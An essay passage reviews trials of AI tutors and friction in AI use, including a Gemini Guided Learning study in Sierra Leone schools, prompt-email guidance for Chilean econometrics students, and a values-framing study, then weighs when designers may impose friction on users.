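Opening Khanmigo by default did not lead pupils to use it more. Teachers can instead build lessons around an AI tutor. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of this approach with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. The trial used Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions and explains steps.

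The researchers randomly chose half of 48 mathematics classes to use the mode in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training. In a Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the goal and gave students starting prompts. Students then worked with the chatbot in pairs, and the teacher led a class discussion and summed up the main points.

After eight weeks, students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Given the margin of error, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google equates the result to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large partly because students in those countries typically gain little in a year.

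Google had asked for 12 hours of use over the trial, and 69% of students reached that, far above the 5% or so that is typical of voluntary tools. Students mainly wanted direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. A teacher in the room and a partner at the same screen may have made it harder to ignore the tool or press it for answers.

The trial can't show that supervision caused the gain. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the benefit could have come from the chatbot, the work in pairs, the new lesson structure or the excitement of using computers. To isolate the teacher's role, researchers would need another group whose students used Gemini for the same number of hours on their own.

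Missing test results add some uncertainty. The AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 students at the final test but only 1,423 in the balanced panel, which normally means students with results at both the start and the end. Google also tested its own product, although an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests.

Students who started stronger gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who began one standard deviation above average, but only about 0.06 for one who began the same distance below. Google suspects that motivation and reading skills held weaker students back. A school that adopts this approach to help students who are behind should therefore measure those students' results separately.

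### Teaching people how to use the tool

Instructions take almost none of a teacher's time, unlike supervision. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested instructions with students on an econometrics course at a Chilean university. The course had its own version of ChatGPT, built from past lecture notes, problem sets and exams.

Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of students got three emails encouraging them to use the chatbot. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points, from 51%, but their exam results were only 0.05 standard deviations higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

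Before the final exam, Gallegos randomly chose about half of the students to get three different emails. Each contained a prompt to paste into the chatbot:

- **Tutoring.** The first prompt told the chatbot to act as a tutor, ask three diagnostic questions and guide the student step by step. It included the sentence "Do not give me the final answer."
- **Practice.** The second asked for five exam-style questions without solutions. The student would answer them one at a time, and the chatbot would correct each answer.
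- **Checking.** The third asked the chatbot to solve a problem, then list its assumptions, common mistakes and any part of its answer that might be wrong.

These emails raised final exam results by 0.22 standard deviations, with a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.41. The pass rate rose by 13 percentage points, from 65%. Among business students, whose exam had two parts, the gain came from the written questions, not the multiple-choice ones.

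The first two prompts added friction only for students who chose to paste them in. Ordinary chatbots were also available to everyone, so the friction was unlikely to drive people away. This makes the trial the most encouraging evidence for optional friction, although it can't separate the effect of those two prompts from that of the third.

Another weakness, which Gallegos doesn't address, is that students might have taken the emails as hints about what to revise. The course's coordinators sent them one or two days before the exam, and the first two named specific topics, including the Gauss–Markov assumptions and the Probit and Logit statistical models. A fairer comparison would send all students the same list of topics and give only half of them the prompts.

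The results also don't fully support the title's contrast between guidance and adoption. The margin of error for the midterm emails runs up to about 0.28 standard deviations, so the emails might have had as large an effect as the guidance. The reported changes in how students used the chatbot come from a survey, because the tool did not track individual use.

Guidance can also describe the AI itself. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave, while GPT-4o suggested the next few words. Some participants first saw charts of the AI's supposed values, such as the importance it placed on family, work and religion. The researchers based the charts on GPT-4o's answers to questions from an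 international survey.

On average, the three groups who saw the charts took 20% less of their text from the AI than the comparison group, who didn't see them. But the difference was significant only for the group that saw the charts without first answering questions about their own values. The AI wrote 23.8% of that group's text, compared with 36.4% for people who saw no charts. Seeing the AI's values next to their own did not clearly reduce how much people used the AI.

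Even the significant result is uncertain, because the test appears to treat the two texts each person wrote as independent. If the researchers had treated the sample as 79 people rather than 158 separate texts, the difference might not have passed their significance threshold.

The study also measured how much text came from the AI, not whether people accepted errors. Using fewer suggestions makes sense in a story about a family recipe, which the AI can't know, but in a routine request for leave it may just mean more typing. The charts might also make people wary of good suggestions, which would be underreliance. But people see the charts once, before they start writing, so they take little time, don't interrupt the writing, and are worth testing on texts with planted errors.

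### Paternalism and the user's own goals

All of these approaches assume that the designer is entitled to change how people use AI. Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as typically unintentional, which is a good argument for intervening. Someone who wants a correct answer and is about to accept a wrong one would probably welcome a well-timed pause. But the argument doesn't apply to people who knowingly hand over a task they don't care to learn, such as formatting a bibliography. Designers often can't tell the two groups apart, so friction can impose the designer's goal on people who already have a good one of their own.

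Collins and colleagues argue that friction respects users' freedom more than hiding the AI's answer does, because people can still get the answer if they want it. This argument works for a second click but less well for a ten-minute wait when the user has only five minutes left, so designers can't use it to justify unlimited friction.

Who would be harmed by a mistake matters more. A pharmacy can reasonably make its pharmacists check every dose, because a mistake would harm the patient. When a mistake would mainly harm the user, the designer has less justification for imposing friction and should normally explain the risk and let the user decide. Schools fall somewhere in between, since they are responsible for what children learn, and children are less able to judge how skipping practice will affect them in the long term.

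The case for holding adults to a goal is stronger when they have set it themselves. If someone tells an AI language tutor that they want to speak Spanish by summer, they have given it a reason to withhold some translations later. They should also be able to change that goal, for example when they are in a pharmacy in Madrid and need a translation immediately.

Some harms don't fit this division. Gao and colleagues worry that AI suggestions make people's writing more alike and more Western in style. Each writer may be happy with the result, and each contributes only a little to the change. Friction to prevent it would make individuals work harder for a benefit that goes mostly to other people, so a designer could hardly claim that it serves the users' own goals.

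Added friction also shouldn't deceive users. When Srinivasan and Thomason's participants had low trust in the AI, some saw a message saying it was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't help, but even if it had, it would have been a poor choice for a product because it was meant to raise trust with a false claim. The researchers recommend telling users when an assistant is estimating their trust.

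To test whether its friction serves users, a company can run a trial and then show them how much time the friction took and how many errors it prevented, or how much it improved their unaided test results. It can then ask whether they would keep the friction. If most would, the company has good grounds to turn it on by default. If most would turn it off even after seeing a real benefit, and their mistakes harm nobody else, the company should let them.
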